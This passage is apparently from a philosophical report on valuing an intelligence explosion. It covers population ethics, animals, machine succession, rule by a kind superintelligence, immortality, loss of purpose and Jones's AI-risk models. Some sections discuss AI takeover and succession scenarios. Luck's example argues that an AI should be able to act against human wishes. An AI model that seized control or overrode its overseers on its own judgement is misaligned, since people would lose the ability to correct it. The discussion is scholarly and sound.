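The impersonal view has no such trouble, because it compares how well people live without asking whether they are the same people. But it faces another serious difficulty, the "repugnant conclusion". Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives Parfit's formulation, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of one trillion, but two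 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have twice that. Superintelligence could make this a practical problem, because a system told to maximise total wellbeing might fill its computers with minds whose lives are barely worth living.

Some philosophers reply that the conclusion is not really repugnant, or that almost every credible theory implies some version of it. Roberts's more immediate worry is that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, people now alive might have to accept terrible lives to prevent it.

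The nonidentity problem is a better reason to reject the narrowest person-affecting view than to accept the total view. A person can care whether people in 2150 are free without believing that two trillion dreary lives are better than ten billion splendid ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers therefore recognise both person-affecting and impersonal value. How much weight they give each can determine whether they should favour hurrying towards an intelligence explosion.

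### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how much is at stake on the impersonal view. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so possible lives are lost each year before people settle other star systems. He calculates this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own.

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Computers powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
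3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer.

The number of human minds that the computers could run at once is therefore

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸,

or a 1 followed by 38 zeros. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to about 10²⁹ a second. He also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that computers could run minds. Ten billion biological people around each star would make 10²³ people, and a second's delay would still cost more than ten trillion lives.

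Bostrom concludes from these figures that preventing extinction matters more than hurrying, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction destroys all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total value. Each percentage point of extinction risk reduces the expected value by a hundredth of that total, as much as a delay of ten million years.

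Write p for the chance of survival if the explosion happens now, L for the length of the future in years, T for the length of the delay, and Δ for the amount by which waiting raises the chance of survival. Waiting is better if

(p + Δ) × (L − T) > p × L.

With a 90% chance of survival and a billion-year future, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about one in 110 million.

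Someone who counts only people now alive would need a much larger gain in safety to justify delay. In the earlier invented example, getting cures ten years sooner averted between 87 million and 400 million deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so waiting ten years would have to reduce the risk of extinction by between 1.1 and 4.9 percentage points to save as many. Even the lower figure is more than a million times the impersonal threshold. Counting years of life instead of deaths, as Bostrom does in later models of when to launch, would change the required reduction again.

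Bostrom had already considered this difference in 2003. He reasoned that if nobody now alive will live to benefit from the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of radically longer lives below about 1%. Present people might gain enormously from advanced technology, but only if they are still alive when it arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, and should care more about speed than a total utilitarian does.

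Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed depends on how dangerous the future remains. If civilisation faces a 0.1% chance of destruction every year for ever, it can expect to last only about a thousand years. A one-year delay then loses about a thousandth of the future, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies about ten years of delay instead of ten million. The argument is strongest if the danger falls almost to zero once people have spread to many stars, or once a superintelligence can keep the peace.

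Someone who takes an impersonal view and puts safety first can accept a hundred-year pause far more easily than a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically reduces what intelligent life could achieve as an existential risk. If people could not settle other stars without superintelligence, a permanent ban would forgo nearly all of those 10³⁸ lives a century.

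### Farmed and wild animals

Bostrom's figures include only human minds. Farmers kill so many animals each year that if a chicken's suffering matters even slightly, the effect of an intelligence explosion on farming could matter as much as its effect on people.

*What could AI mean for animals?*, a newsletter from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is pessimistic about the near future. The meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which made it more efficient, but has largely avoided technologies that would mainly benefit the animals. AI has followed a similar pattern. Some sensors detect when a sow is about to crush her piglets and prompt her to move, but for each such use there are many that raise output. For example, a Microsoft system helped a shrimp producer get 50% more from each acre, presumably by packing the shrimp more closely.

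The long run looks somewhat better for animals. A superintelligence might make food from plants, fungi or cultured cells that is cheaper and tastier than meat. Open Philanthropy puts more hope in this than in greater wealth, because people can already afford to end factory farming and choose not to. AI has far more room to improve food production from cells than factory farming, because animals' bodies limit how efficient farms can become.

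In *AGI & Animals*, Tremlett (2026) hosted an online debate about whether advanced AI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. One participant noticed a slight majority for "no" and much uncertainty. Others pointed out that most animals are wild, so their fate could matter more than that of farmed animals. A superintelligence might find ways to relieve hunger and disease among wild animals, which people do not know how to do on a large scale. It might also help people create ecosystems on other planets, and so multiply whatever suffering nature contains.

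Another participant argued that AI safety deserves no credit if factory farming ends, because the alternative to a safe superintelligence may be one that kills everyone, which would also end farming. The argument holds for that comparison, but relative to slow progress, an explosion that replaced farms decades early would spare a huge number of animals. The same participant doubted that anyone's overall judgement on the question was better than chance. That seems right about wild animals on other planets but too pessimistic about farmed ones, because meat producers respond to prices fairly predictably.

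### Is the end of all sentient life worse than human extinction?

If people died out and animals survived, farms would close and most wild animals would live much as before. The end of all sentient life would kill those animals too and remove any chance of another species developing science or music. Anyone who values that chance, or thinks that many animals have lives worth living, will consider this worse than human extinction alone, while someone who counts only humans will see no difference between the two.

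Some views reverse the ranking. Antinatalists, as Roberts uses the term, believe that human extinction would be better than survival even if future people would have been happy. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and in the strictest version happiness doesn't count at all.

They have serious reasons. Many people doubt that any number of pleasant afternoons could make up for an hour of the worst pain, particularly if the pain and the afternoons go to different people. An empty planet would have nobody on it to miss being happy. Life in the wild may also be worse than it looks. Many species produce thousands of young, most of which starve or are eaten within days. If those young can feel, nature may contain more suffering than happiness.

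The result depends on how much extra weight suffering gets. Consider a life with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If the two count equally, the life is worth 80. If suffering counts five times as much, it is worth 0. If suffering counts ten times as much, it is worth −100, and a world full of such lives would be worse than an empty one.

Critics find the strict view unacceptable because it implies that the world would be better if everyone died painlessly tonight, although most people want to go on living and think the good in their lives outweighs the bad. A negative utilitarian may answer that this outcome would be better but that nobody has the right to bring it about. That answer relies on a rule about killing, which a view concerned only with suffering does not provide. Roberts rejects antinatalism because she can't see how a happy child who harms nobody could make the world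 worse.

Another reply, which should appeal even to people who care only about suffering, is that human extinction would leave wild animals to suffer with nobody to help them, whereas people with a superintelligence might help. Ending all life would stop that suffering too, but we know very little about which animals feel or how good their lives are, and nobody could undo it if we were wrong.

These replies are convincing against the strict view, but much less so against someone who gives suffering two or three times the weight of happiness. That person can consider the end of all life a terrible loss and still think a future of lasting mass suffering would be worse.

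### The case for replacement by machines

Chalmers suggested, only as a possibility, that replacing humans with nonhuman systems might be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He also thought the moral calculation could go either way in a choice between enhancing human beings and creating an objectively better species.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was more enthusiastic. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that robots would surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years, and suggested that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor". In a 1995 magazine interview, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, he called robots "a continuation of us". He thought they would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation of children does. In his account, the change happens without force, as people buy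 better and better robots because they like them, and the human race enjoys a long and comfortable retirement.

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by rewarding it for what it does. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives a four-step argument that AI will succeed humanity.

1. No government or organisation acts for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
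2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will go on from human-level AI to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable. Even if he is right, inevitability doesn't make it good. He welcomes it because it would begin a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent beings arise through design instead of reproduction. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, he urges his audience to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He is more cautious in the interview, where he accepts that some outcomes would be bad and says that change should be voluntary.

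Sutton also says that we will understand the minds we design, but engineers cannot read the goals of today's neural networks. Patel objects that kinship does not guarantee good values either. The Nazis were human, and people would still be alarmed at handing the future to them.

Moravec's comparison with children also fails for a violent takeover. Parents die eventually, but their children don't normally kill them. A takeover that killed eight billion people would cut their lives short, which would count against it on an impersonal view as well.

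Peaceful replacement is harder to object to. Suppose that people live long and happy lives, choose not to have children, and leave the world to machines. This is like Glover's infertility pill, except that humanity has successors. Someone who counts only people now alive has no reason to object, and someone with an impersonal view should object only if the machines' lives would contain less value than the human lives they replaced.

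Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁵ times as many digital minds as biological people could exist. People who remained in control could create happy digital minds themselves, so reaching those numbers doesn't require anyone to die. A total utilitarian might accept the death of everyone now alive as a small loss compared with that many happy lives, but replacement is better only if the machines would put the stars to better use than people would.

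Humanity's record with farm animals gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Open Philanthropy guesses that people would treat sentient AI systems well if they seemed human and badly if they resembled animals or worked out of sight in a server farm.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

People who oppose replacement are sometimes accused of speciesism, or unfairly favouring their own species. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of it. They reject the charge in their own case, saying that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values unlike ours, and that they want humanity to build superintelligence someday.

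They object to the superintelligence that companies would build by rushing ahead now. They think it might not be conscious, and they doubt that even a conscious one would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds don't value the existence of minds different from themselves. A superintelligence like that would take the resources that other civilisations need, including any that would have welcomed a diversity of minds.

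Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone, takes apart the stars, and fills galaxies with vaguely human puppets that perform strange dances. No two puppets make the same sounds, so the show is extremely complex, but the puppets feel nothing and nobody is watching. The parable is a good answer to Chalmers's suggestion because intelligence and complexity seem to have little value if nobody experiences anything.

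Yudkowsky and Soares's case against replacement rests on a forecast that a rushed superintelligence would have goals almost unconnected with anything of value, so it does not show that replacement would be bad in principle. The tests of current models instead gave some evidence that the models have distorted versions of human values. A superintelligence with such values might create many minds, some happy and some miserable, and we can't rank that future without knowing the proportions.

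They are more convincing when they deny that people must choose between racing ahead and keeping the universe for humans for ever. If waiting would make good successors more likely, someone who shares Sutton's hopes should also favour it. A century's delay would take up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

### Would the machines feel anything?

Scientists have no accepted theory of which physical systems have experiences. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, a computer could have it. But if it depends on some feature of living brains, even a superintelligence might have no experiences.

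Open Philanthropy mentions a survey of 166 consciousness researchers, most of whom said that machines "probably" or "definitely" could have consciousness. Even if they are right that it is possible, the particular machines an intelligence explosion produced might not be conscious. Asking the machines would not settle the matter, because a system trained on human writing learns how people describe feelings whether or not it has any. If consciousness doesn't help a system design better AI, it could also disappear over successive generations during the explosion without anyone noticing.

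An invented example shows how this uncertainty affects the case for replacement. Suppose that a human-led future is worth 1,000 and a future of flourishing machines is worth 10,000. There is a 50% chance that the machines feel anything and, if they do, a 10% chance that they flourish. If every other possibility is worth nothing, replacement has an expected value of

0.5 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 500,

which is half the value of the human-led future. If there are ten times as many machines, the expected value rises to 5,000 and replacement looks much better. But if the machines are equally likely to be just as miserable, the total is zero however many there are. Large numbers therefore help the case for replacement only if there is some reason to expect the machines' lives to be good.

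Machine consciousness also matters if people stay in control. Moravec expected "few qualms" about keeping superior machines in bondage, because engineers could build robots to enjoy serving people. Bondage would not harm robots that feel nothing. But if the robots can suffer and engineers have trained them only to seem content, the people they serve might never learn of their suffering.

### Where the ranking reverses

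The table ranks five outcomes from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and tied outcomes share a number. It assumes that any killing is quick and painless, and that wild animals survive in every outcome except the last. Except in the final column, it also assumes that wild animals' lives are good on balance and that people's happiness is greater than the suffering on farms. Successor machines are assumed to greatly outnumber people and, if they feel anything, to be always happy.

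| Outcome | Only people now alive count | All present and future people count | All sentient beings count, and the successors feel | All sentient beings count, but the successors feel nothing | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People thrive, and factory farming continues | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The last people live equally well, and machines succeed them | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Successor machines kill everyone | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
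| An unfeeling AI kills everyone and creates no successors | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| All sentient life ends | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The third and fourth columns use the same moral view and differ only on whether the machines feel, which decides whether a violent takeover by the successors ranks above or below a future in which people thrive. The first and last rows reverse because someone who counts only suffering will prefer an empty world to any world with farms in it. Peaceful replacement ranks above violent replacement in every column but the last, where a painless death counts as an improvement because it spares people their remaining suffering. Someone who wants machines to inherit the universe because the machines would be happy therefore has no reason to prefer a takeover that kills people.

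## Judging the disputed outcomes: rule by machines, endless life and the loss of purpose

People who agree about whose good counts can still disagree about what that good consists of. Almost everyone thinks dying of cancer at forty is bad. But some people would welcome a life run by a kind and competent machine, while others would find it humiliating. Many would love to live for a thousand years, or never work again, and many would dread it. More facts about superintelligence wouldn't settle these disagreements, so anyone assessing an intelligence explosion has to judge each one.

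### Chalmers's four places for humans

Chalmers sees four possible places for people in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are.

- **Extinction:** no people remain.
- **Isolation:** people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world.
- **Inferiority:** people and machines share a world, but people are the lesser party.
- **Integration:** people become superintelligent themselves.

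Extinction is undesirable for anyone who wants to live. Chalmers expects many people to dislike isolation too, because it would mean ignoring progress elsewhere. Living as the machines' inferiors may be unworkable, since they would think so much faster than people, and it could make human lives much less significant. He says it might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

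Chalmers prefers the remaining option, integration. People might enhance their brains, replace them gradually with artificial parts, or "upload" themselves by having a machine scan the brain and run it as a program. He thinks they would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually to keep pace. Whether they would survive depends on whether an upload would be conscious and the same person. He leans towards thinking that an upload could be conscious, but if it could not, integration would also lead to extinction.

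Integration also leaves out anyone who refuses it. People who kept their own brains would live among superintelligent neighbours, in the inferior position that Chalmers wants to avoid. So even under his preferred outcome, we would have to judge how bad inferiority would be.

### A cruel ruler and a kind one

Life under subjugation can vary greatly with the ruler. A cruel ruler might keep people in camps, hungry and afraid. A kind one might keep them healthy and rich and let them choose their friends, homes and hobbies, but make every important decision itself, from the laws to the use of other planets. Philosophers usually divide accounts of well-being into three types. Life under the cruel ruler is bad on all three, but they differ on whether life under the kind ruler is bad.

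If well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain, a kind machine ruler would be good for people. Most would live better than they do today, and losing control would matter only if it made them anxious or resentful. But on this view the ruler might do even better by drugging everyone into permanent bliss, which many people see as a reason to reject the view.

If well-being is getting what one wants, life under a kind machine ruler would be better for some people than for others. A woman who wants health, a garden and grandchildren can have all three, but her sister, who wants to help govern their town, can't have what she wants. The ruler could satisfy the sister by changing her desires, so philosophers who hold this view often count only desires that people form with good information and without manipulation. That rules out desires produced by brainwashing, but perhaps not those shaped by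 habit, and children who grow up under such a ruler may never want to govern anything.

On the third account, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life. The kind ruler provides some of these goods and takes away others, so whether its rule is good for people depends on how much each one matters. For example, a father whose daughter would otherwise die of leukaemia could reasonably give up his vote to save her.

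None of these accounts implies that someone who is now poor and ill would be worse off under kind rule. To condemn such rule for everyone, we need a reason to object to the ruler's power itself.

### Freedom under a friendly machine

The republican tradition in political philosophy supplies such a reason. On this view, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of a slave, who was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that pets remain under their owner's power even when the owner is kind.

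1. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests or opinions.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
3. People could neither contest its decisions effectively nor overthrow it.
4. It would therefore dominate them, however kindly it behaved.

A friendly AI might ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful servant, but says that governments have to listen because citizens can ultimately remove them, whereas an AI that chooses to listen can stop. Engineers might instead make it impossible for the AI ever to want to harm people. Sparrow thinks people's freedom would require something like this, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake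 in its idea of what is good for us.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God, who could interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Some readers will accept that conclusion but may find another of Luck's examples harder to answer. In it, humans grow decadent on superintelligent technology and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI could stop them only if it were able to act against their wishes. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while leaving a ruler able to interfere when that is right, much as parents can with their children.

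This shows that domination can do more good than harm, but not that people could recognise a ruler who would use the power well. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be such a ruler. Parents who abuse their power may have to answer to a court that understands what they did. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rost's tests for a superintelligent authority include whether people can hold it accountable and correct it. Both would be hard for citizens who could not follow the reasons for its decisions.

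Being at a ruler's mercy also matters to people who care only about pleasure. Suppose the kind ruler cannot be removed and has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel. The chance that it stays kind for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

For Pettit, domination comes in degrees, and slow progress would not free people from it. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already influence people in ways they may not notice and can do little to control. Only the domination that an intelligence explosion would add counts against it. If a benevolent machine ruled, a professor in Oslo would lose much of her freedom, while a prisoner in a North Korean labour camp might gain some.

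### Would endless life become tedious?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that living for ever would be unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, whose father tried out an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. By Williams's count she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." Nothing gives her joy any more, so she refuses another dose of the elixir and dies.

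Williams's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as wanting food or pain relief, make sense only if a person will go on living. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give a person a reason to go on living.

1. A person has reason to go on living only if she has categorical desires.
2. Only certain kinds of things can interest a person with a particular character, and in an endless life she would exhaust them.
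3. An endless life would therefore eventually give her no reason to continue.

She could escape by acquiring a new character with new interests, but then Williams would doubt that she was still the same person.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, attack the second premise. They think Williams treats life as a library with a fixed number of books, although people keep writing new books and can find more in old ones by rereading them. They say some pleasures are also repeatable, and quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years. Other desires, such as the desire to cure diseases, concern the world instead of oneself, and new diseases keep appearing. They also cite Connie Rosati's point that boredom depends on temperament, since some people find almost everything interesting.

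These replies show that boredom isn't inevitable for everyone. Gorman's middle position is that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but nobody has good reason to expect to be one of them. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) holds that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems fair, since nobody has yet lived much past 120.

A cure for ageing wouldn't require anyone to make Gorman's bet. People who did not age could still die in accidents or refuse further treatment, as Makropulos did. According to the podcast *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), Fischer prefers greatly extended life to true immortality for this reason. Someone who wanted to live to 300 but tired of life at 250 would still have lived far longer than 80 years. Choosing to die would not always be easy, since a person might stay alive for a family that couldn't bear to lose her.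 But the possibility of boredom is a much better argument against compulsory immortality than against medicine that slows ageing.

### If the powerful never died

A long life could be good for each person who has it and still be bad for society. Cave and Fischer debate both this possibility and the problem of boredom in *Should You Choose to Live Forever*. Cave argues that anyone hoping for immortality faces a series of dilemmas, including overpopulation and social injustice.

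Wealth would become more concentrated. A woman who invests $100,000 at 3% a year above inflation, and spends none of it, has about $240,000 after thirty years and $710 million after three hundred. Inheritance already concentrates wealth to some extent, but heirs divide fortunes, waste them and pay tax on them. If only rich people could afford the treatment at first, they would also have a head start of decades.

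Entrenched power could be a worse problem. Death removes dictators, and it also makes room for new judges, professors and company directors. If nobody had aged since 1800, people who grew up owning slaves would still be voting. Some of them would have changed their minds, but much moral progress may have happened because younger people replaced older ones.

Taxes, term limits and public funding for the treatment could reduce these problems, and would do less harm than letting everyone die. But the people who would have to approve these measures are often the ones who would lose from them. Longer lives are less dangerous in a democracy with term limits than in a dictatorship, so how much the social objections should count could depend on the kind of government in place when the treatment arrives.

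### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well. They then live in a "solved world", where human effort is not needed for any practical purpose and technology can reshape human nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with older, "shallow" utopias, in which people still fall ill and go without things but society handles these problems better.

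Losing one's job is the easier part of the problem. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls this "shallow redundancy" and would answer it with a culture of leisure, in which people learn to live well through art, sport, nature and conversation. "Deep redundancy" affects leisure too. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and brain editing could let them speak Italian without lessons, so nobody would need to run for their health or study in order to learn.

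Bostrom is fairly optimistic even so. He thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning, and that AI could give people "artificial purpose" by designing challenges for them. Chess is some evidence for the second idea, since millions of people still play and care who wins even though ordinary computers have beaten the world's best players for years. But most of them also have other things to do, so chess doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

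He also questions whether a meaningful life has to be useful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory says it must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a solved world could no longer do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories. He also criticises the book for not explaining how to weigh lost meaning against gained pleasure, which an overall assessment requires. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson quotes a reviewer who complains that the book surveys possible answers and then runs out of time.

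Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises a different objection, that Bostrom worries too much about the values of present-day academics in rich Western countries. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and someone who lived for millions of years would probably come to feel differently about purpose. The point about academics is a good one, since their jobs are unusually interesting, and a woman who sews shirts for twelve hours a day might be delighted if her work were no longer needed.

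A mother may still want her children to need her, and a machine could perhaps comfort them more skilfully than she does. Even so, a frightened child usually wants his own mother. Much of what people do for friends and family has value because of who does it, and Bostrom sees social life as an important source of purpose. The loss would probably fall hardest on doctors, scientists and others whose sense of worth comes from being useful to strangers.

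The loss of purpose also weakens the case for very long lives. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's best example of an inexhaustible project was curing disease, and machines might take over that project after an intelligence explosion. According to IEET, the website of a technology ethics institute, Samuel Scheffler objects that Williams's examples are not really about immortality. That seems right, because a researcher could lose her sense of purpose at forty if a machine finished her life's work overnight.

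### When a judgement is a number and when it is a veto

Most of these judgements can enter an assessment as numbers. The following example uses invented probabilities, and its arithmetic comes from none of the works above. Let an outcome as good as slow progress count as 0 and a good outcome as 1. An intelligence explosion has a 60% chance of a good outcome, a 5% chance of subjugation and a 35% chance of leaving people about as well off as slow progress would. If subjugation is k times as bad as a good outcome is good, the expected value is

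0.60 × 1 − 0.05 × k.

The total is zero when k = 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12, so it turns negative only if subjugation is more than twelve times as bad as a good outcome is good. If you would refuse to exchange thirteen years of ordinary life for twelve years in the good world and one under the machines, your k is above twelve.

| Judgement of life under the machines | Value of subjugation | Expected value of the explosion |
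|---|---|---|
| Kind rule is almost as good as the good outcome | +0.8 | 0.64 |
| Kind rule is as bad as the good outcome is good | −1 | 0.55 |
| Harsh rule is twelve times as bad | −12 | 0 |
| Cruel rule is twenty times as bad | −20 | −0.40 |

At these odds, the dispute between Sparrow and Luck over rule by kind machines changes the total very little, but whether the machines are kind or cruel can reverse the verdict. The threshold of twelve also depends on the odds. It would fall to six if the chance of subjugation were 10%, with the extra five percentage points taken from the neutral outcomes.

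Judgements about long life and purpose change the value of the good outcome. If a loss of purpose takes away a quarter of that value, the threshold falls from twelve to nine. If much longer lives double the value, the threshold rises to twenty-four. These judgements may therefore matter more than their place in the debate suggests, because they apply to the outcome with a 60% chance rather than the 5% one.

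Some people would reject an intelligence explosion outright if they judged even its best outcome to be bad. Luck compares the choice to boarding a plane. If the best that can happen is that hijackers hold everyone for a few traumatic days before letting them go, a sensible passenger stays at home whatever the odds. Likewise, if life as a machine's pet is the best possible result and still a bad one, nobody needs to estimate probabilities. The argument works only if staying at home is better. A man who will die without an operation in another city might board even that plane, and Sparrow allows that some circumstances might justify becoming an AI's pet. Integration, or a superintelligence that people can still control, would also be better than the best result open to Luck's passenger.

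A stricter veto rules out any option with a chance of subjugation, however small, which amounts to giving subjugation a value of minus infinity. But slow progress also carries some chance of lasting tyranny, so this veto rules out both an intelligence explosion and slow progress. Someone who holds it can still choose the option with the lower chance of subjugation, but that requires estimating the chances after all.

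## Weighing growth against extinction: Charles Jones's models

The examples so far have used invented values. The economist Charles Jones, who also built the model of bottlenecks to growth, bases his values on what people will pay to lower their risk of dying. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue with AI that could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. He wants to find out which assumptions determine the answer, and doesn't claim to settle the question. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

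### How long should the AI run?

Jones imagines a planner who can switch on an advanced AI, run it for as many years as she likes, and then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption grows quickly, but each year carries the same small chance of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so either everyone dies immediately or people live at the higher level of consumption for ever.

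| Symbol | Meaning | Jones's value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Years the AI runs | The planner's choice |
| g | Yearly growth in consumption while it runs | 10% |
| δ | Yearly chance of extinction while it runs | 1% or 2% |
| c | Consumption per person | 1 today, rising to e^(gT) |
| v(c) | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 today |
| γ | How fast extra consumption loses its value | 1, 2 or 3 |

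Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up". Growth of 10% is an optimistic assumption about AI, since it is five times the long-run American rate. The figure of six has a firmer basis. American estimates put the value of preventing a death at around $10 million. For a forty-year-old with forty years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, about six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000.

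Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g. It also brings a chance δ of losing lives worth v(c) times consumption, so its expected cost is δ × v(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when

v(c*) = g/δ,

where c* is consumption at the best stopping point. The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply gains and losses equally.

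With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With a 2% risk, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption today, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

How long v(c) takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on the utility function, which gives the value of living for a year at each level of consumption. Jones uses a standard one:

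u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

Death scores zero, and the constant ū sets how much better than death life is. These are his results for a 1% yearly risk.

| γ | Consumption rises by | Years the AI runs | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | a factor of 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

So a planner with logarithmic utility should accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, while one with a γ of 2 should stop within five years. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) says people's measured choices imply a γ of about 1.5. By Jones's formula, a planner with that value would run the AI for about eight years, at a total risk of about 8%.

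### What wealth can add to a life

The results differ so much because of diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of consumption adds less value than the one before. With a γ of 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. A year at today's average American consumption is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and no level of consumption raises it above 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life at most a sixth better, a small gain compared with the loss of all its value in death.

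With logarithmic utility, the score has no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds 0.7. A 55-fold rise in consumption takes the score from 6 to 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth 6.7, more than a certain 6. With a γ of 2, the same gamble offers a two-thirds chance of just under 7, which is worth only 4.7. Jones says in his lecture slides that people need more years to enjoy what they already have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

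Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With a γ of 2, a woman who lives on half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption. At a 2% yearly risk of extinction, which the average American should refuse, she should want the AI to run for a little over five years. But this assumes that her income would grow as fast as everyone else's, and it may not if other people own the machines. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Jones's Stanford institute, SIEPR, quotes his worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

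In *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), written for effective altruists, Tom Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling on utility. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago, for example, could not have bought antibiotics. If an intelligence explosion raised the ceiling from 7 to 9, the highest acceptable risk in a single gamble on unlimited wealth would rise from 14% (1 − 6/7) to 33% (1 − 6/9). This is a serious weakness in the cautious results, because economists estimate γ from choices among things people can already buy.

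### When AI also makes people live longer

Jones's second model suits an intelligence explosion better, since a superintelligence might not let anyone switch it off. The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. If U stands for the total value of all future years, with later years counting for less, the highest acceptable risk is

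δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, while halving the death rate makes the acceptable risk several times higher.

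Longer life has this effect because the ceiling does not limit its value. Before discounting, each of fifty extra years at today's consumption is worth 6. Extinction takes away years of life, so the gain and the loss are in the same units.

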